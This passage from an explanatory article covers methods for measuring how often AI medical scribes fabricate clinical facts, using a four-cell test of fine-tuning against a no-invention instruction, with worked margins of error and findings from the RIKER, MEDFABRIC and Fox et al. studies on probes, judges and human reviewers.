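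The auditor general recommended giving accuracy, security and bias controls more weight in future, with a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the added weight, arguing that its mandatory requirements and scored criteria together weighted these controls appropriately. It agreed to set minimum scores and said it would consider live demonstrations.

Ontario's main safeguard is the doctor's review. Guidelines tell doctors to review each note before relying on it, but the approved scribes didn't have to make them confirm that they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed only to explore with vendors whether future scribes could require that confirmation. A communiqué from the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) called the inaccuracies a manageable risk, provided that buyers are disciplined and people review the notes. It also describes a national plan to fund one-year scribe licences for up to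 10,000 primary-care clinicians.

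## A test that separates the effect of training from the effect of the instruction

Ontario's buyers compared each scribe's notes with two recordings, which showed that many products invent things but not why they do. A hospital that chooses its own model and writes its own prompt can learn more by testing the starting model and the domain model on the same records, each with and without the prohibition.

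The starting model must be the exact version that the developer fine-tuned. Everything except the training and the prohibition should stay fixed, including the rest of the prompt, the temperature, the output format and how the software handles an invalid reply. A fallback phrase such as "not mentioned" should appear in the prompts both with and without the prohibition, because otherwise the test measures the combined effect of the phrase and the prohibition. The test records must not come from the fine-tuning data, since the fine-tuned model might have memorized them.

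### Records with a fact removed

The testers should remove a fact from some records, so that any definite value the model gives for it must be fabricated, as in Usman's forms. For example, if a doctor says aloud while examining a patient that the lungs are clear, the testers keep the original transcript and make a second version without that remark.

| The note has | Original transcript | Remark removed |
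|---|---|---|
| "Lungs clear" | Correct | Fabrication |
| "Chest: not mentioned" | Needless abstention | Correct abstention |
| No chest line | Omission | No error, unless the format requires the line |

Only results on the original transcripts would show whether a model writes "not mentioned" everywhere. Format also needs a separate score because a model that often refuses or returns an unreadable file can look safe.

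Removing a fact completely is hard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to remove every trace of chosen facts from clinical notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Transcripts have the same problem. If the doctor later says "since your chest is fine", the edited transcript still supports the line about the lungs.

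The testers should list the facts from the transcript, because doctors' own notes are a poor standard for checking a model's output. Fox and colleagues audited 98 reference notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The notes averaged 7 discrepancies each in one collection and 11 in the other.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative. Each cell has its own 200 records, all from different consultations. The rate is the share of notes with at least one fabrication.

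| Model | Without the prohibition | With the prohibition | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 6% | 14 | 70% |
| Domain model | 34% | 22% | 12 | 35% |

A hospital that intends to use the prohibition anyway mainly needs to compare the two models with it in place. The domain model's rate is 16 points higher. With independent records, the 95% margin of error for this difference is

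$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{200} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

or about 7 points. The true difference plausibly lies between 9 and 23 points, so the domain model clearly fabricates more often.

It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning weakened the prohibition. The prohibition removes 14 points from one model's rate and 12 from the other's. The 2-point gap between these effects is called the interaction, and its margin of error includes the uncertainty of all four cells:

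$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.34 \times 0.66 + 0.22 \times 0.78}{200}} \approx 0.11$$

With a margin of 11 points, the test can't show whether the prohibition removes more points from one model than from the other.

After the prohibition, 30% of the starting model's fabrications remain, compared with 65% of the domain model's, a share 2.2 times as large. The 95% interval for that ratio, about 1.1 to 4.3, only just excludes 1, so on this scale the test does show that the prohibition works less well after fine-tuning. The hospital should choose its scale before the test, or it may be tempted to report whichever gives the more convenient result.

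Larger samples help, but small interactions need very large ones. With rates like these, an 80% chance of detecting a true interaction takes about 480 records per cell if the interaction is 10 points, and about 12,000 if it is 2 points. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that does similar calculations for comparisons between two models. The library also adjusts for the number of comparisons, which matters here because four scores and several contrasts give many chances of a false positive.

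These margins account only for the choice of records. A second fine-tuning run on different examples, or another wording of the prohibition, could give different results. That matters to a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about fine-tuning in general, but not much to a hospital choosing between two finished models.

### Using the same records in every cell

If all four cells share the same 200 records, the test needs a quarter as many consultations and usually gives smaller margins. Some consultations invite fabrication from any model, and comparing the models on the same consultation removes much of that shared difficulty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends such paired comparisons for this reason. If $A$ and $B$ are two models' average scores on the same questions, then

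$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The covariance is large when the two models tend to fail on the same questions.

Suppose, as a favourable case, that the records differ only in difficulty. A record that produces a fabrication in one cell then also produces one in every cell with a higher fabrication rate. For example, any record on which the starting model fabricates despite the prohibition also produces a fabrication in the other three cells. The margin on the 16-point difference falls from 6.6 points to 5.1, and the margin on the interaction from 11 to 7. This improvement is useful, but an interaction of 2 points would still be undetectable.

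Related records within a cell create the opposite problem. An original transcript and its edited version share nearly all their text, so they provide less information than two separate consultations. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula that allows for such clusters. Another method is to recalculate the result many times from random samples of whole consultations. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues confirmed 10.5% of the candidate errors they reviewed. The 95% interval was 9.7% to 11.3% when they treated the candidates as independent, and twice as wide, 8.9% to 12.1%, when they resampled whole consultations.

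Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the worked example, the correct margin would be between 11 and 17 points instead of 7, and even the 16-point difference might be in doubt.

### Zero fabrications in 200 notes

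Suppose instead that one cell produces 200 notes without a single fabrication. If the true rate is $p$ and the notes are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%$$

A model that fabricates in 1.5% of its notes would therefore pass the test about one time in twenty. In a hospital that writes 1,000 notes a week, that rate means 15 notes with fabrications every week. (The formula that Mahaboob Ali and colleagues used for genome-writing plans gives a slightly higher limit, 1.9%, because it belongs to a two-sided interval.)

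The percentage of statements that are fabricated can change differently from the percentage of notes that contain a fabrication. If 200 notes contain 20 statements each and 40 of the 4,000 statements are fabricated, the statement rate is 1%. The note rate is 20% if each fabrication is in a different note, but only 5% if each affected note contains four.

Fine-tuning also often changes the length of notes, and longer notes have more chances to contain a fabrication. If statements are independent, a model that fabricates 1% of them and writes 20 per note will have a fabrication in about 18% of its notes. A domain model that fabricates only 0.8% but writes 40 per note will have one in about 27%.

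Real errors seem to cluster, though it is hard to tell how much. Fox and colleagues confirmed 618 errors of all kinds in 565 notes, or 1.09 per note. If these were scattered at random, about 66% of notes would have at least one, but only 31% did. Part of the gap comes from counting the same error more than once, since several searches could find it. Their estimates of the number of distinct errors range from about 265 to 529, which would put the expected share of notes with an error between 37% and 61%.

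### Documents built from known facts

Removing facts from real transcripts takes a lot of checking. The RIKER method (Roig, 2025, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*) avoids this by starting with the facts. A program fills a database with invented people, leases, sales visits and staff evaluations, then uses templates to turn the entries into documents. The database is also the answer key, so another program can score the replies without a human or a language model as judge.

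Ordinary questions are about something in the documents, such as the monthly rent on a lease. Probe questions are about something missing from them, such as a person who is never mentioned or the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause. The only correct reply to a probe question is that the information is unknown or doesn't apply. The RIKER studies compare openly available models, but they don't vary fine-tuning or whether the models are told not to invent facts, so they are useful here mainly for their method of measurement.

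Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 models this way. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B answered 91% and 90% of single-document questions correctly, but GLM fabricated answers to 3% of the probes and Llama to 50%. Roig concludes that finding facts and resisting fabrication are distinct abilities. They are still somewhat related, since all seven models that answered fewer than 70% of the single-document questions correctly also fabricated answers to about 40% of the probes or more. But a hospital that tested only whether a model finds facts in a chart would learn little about how often it invents them.

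Fabrication also tended to rise with document length. The table gives the share of probes with a fabricated answer, at each model's best temperature.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |

The lowest rates at the three lengths were 1.2%, 3.2% and 10.3%, but these were the best of 35, 26 and 11 models respectively, so following single models across lengths is a better guide. Two models with the same rate on short documents had very different rates on long ones. The models are from 2025 and their rates will be out of date, but it still makes sense to test a scribe on records as long as the ones it will receive.

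RIKER also includes an example of a misleading zero. In the first study, GLM 4.5 fabricated nothing at 32,000 tokens, but that test had only about 11 probes. Each was asked eight times, and the repeats weren't independent. Zero out of 11 is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%. The second study tested the same model with four sets of 150 probes on longer documents and found a rate of 2.1%. Small tests can also make a rate look too high. Qwen3 Next 80B's rate was 41% in the first study and 7% in the second.

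### One wrong word in a medical answer

A program can score RIKER's answers because it is given exactly what to look for, but somebody checking a finished clinical note has to find the error first. *MEDFABRIC* (Kwok, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and models find such errors, using 646 pairs of medical answers. The two answers in a pair are nearly identical, but one contains a small factual error, such as "without head injuries" instead of "with head injuries". GPT-4o wrote both, so the writing style doesn't reveal which one has the error.

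Three reviewers with biomedical training examined 120 pairs, with a short passage of evidence for each, and their majority score was 53.3% macro F1. Macro F1 is the average of the $F_1$ scores for two classes, "correct" and "fabricated", where $F_1$ combines precision and recall as in the test by He and colleagues. With equal numbers of correct and fabricated answers, calling everything correct gives 33.3% and tossing a coin gives about 50%. The reviewers' score corresponds to picking the right answer in 64 of the 120 pairs, which is within the range of chance.

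The paper calls the reviewers expert clinicians, although it also says that licensed clinicians would give a firmer estimate. The task was also unusually hard, because Kwok and colleagues had kept only errors that a language model had missed, and the passage often lacked the fact needed to expose the error. On the 106 pairs with a confirmed contradiction, the reviewers' score rose to 58.5%. The result shows that readers do poorly without the right evidence, but it doesn't show that doctors miss half the errors in notes about their own patients.

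Evidence made a large difference to automated judges as well.

| Judge | Macro F1, correct passage | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 60.2% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.1% | 57.4% | 35.0% |

The paper's abstract describes a strong model falling from 91% to 35%, but the 35% figure is for the small model. A judge given the full transcript of a consultation is closer to the case in the first column, if the transcript is accurate. If the speech recognition dropped a "not", the judge may approve a false note.

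Kwok and colleagues also had the judge abstain when the question and the passage shared few words. This raised its score from 61% to 74%, but it answered only half of the cases. The wrong passages in this test were easy to spot because they were about other topics. A passage from the wrong visit by the same patient would probably go undetected.

Changes to a negation were the hardest common type of error to catch. One detector with access to evidence caught 59% of them, compared with 76% of changed numbers. That is a worry for clinical notes, which contain many phrases like "no fever" and "no chest pain".

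### Automated judges and human reviewers

Many errors are omissions, which LLM judges often miss. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether an LLM judge given the transcript scored the faulty note lower. Eight versions of the judge did so for 79% to 94% of added or altered facts, counting ties as half, but for only 50% to 63% of omissions, where 50% is chance. Judges in the four-cell test could therefore fail to notice when a model fabricates less only because it leaves more out.

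Asking narrower questions helped models detect omissions. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, it flagged 25% to 37% of the notes with omissions, depending on the version, and 3% to 6% of the clean ones. The best ordinary judge flagged 8% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. The edited records allow a narrow question because the testers know which fact is missing and can ask only whether the note states it.

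Even a fairly good judge distorts the comparison between cells. If it flags a share $t$ of the notes that contain a fabrication and a share $f$ of those that don't, then

$$\text{observed rate} = f + (t-f) \times \text{true rate}$$

With $t = 80\%$ and $f = 10\%$, the true rates of 6% and 22% in the worked example appear as 14.2% and 25.4%, and the difference shrinks from 16 points to 11. The prohibition would seem to remove 41% of the starting model's fabrications instead of 70%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this relation and estimates $t$ and $f$ from a small set of human-labelled outputs. The hospital should label some notes from every cell, since a judge may make more mistakes on notes in the domain model's style.

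The judge's instructions must be identical in all four cells. When Fox and colleagues replaced a strict review instruction with a lenient one, using the same model and evidence, the share of candidate errors the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A change that large between cells would obscure any effect of training or of the prohibition.

Clinicians also disagree, particularly about how much an error matters. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), pairs of clinical reviewers judged whether an error planted in a medical answer would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and they agreed on 69% of 117 cases. Invented evidence was among the error types they disagreed about most, because it can make a conclusion look better supported without changing it. It is therefore safer to give separate scores for whether a statement is fabricated and how much harm it might do.

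Published results on human review vary widely. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But in an experiment by Biro and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reading AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The difference in tasks may explain much of the gap, since a garbled word is easier to notice than a fluent but false sentence.

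Unlike all these judges and reviewers, the doctor who held the consultation knows whether they listened to the patient's chest. That helps only if the doctor reads the line about the chest exam before signing the note. A hospital could measure how often doctors catch invented findings by adding a few to draft notes from mock consultations and counting how many the doctors remove.
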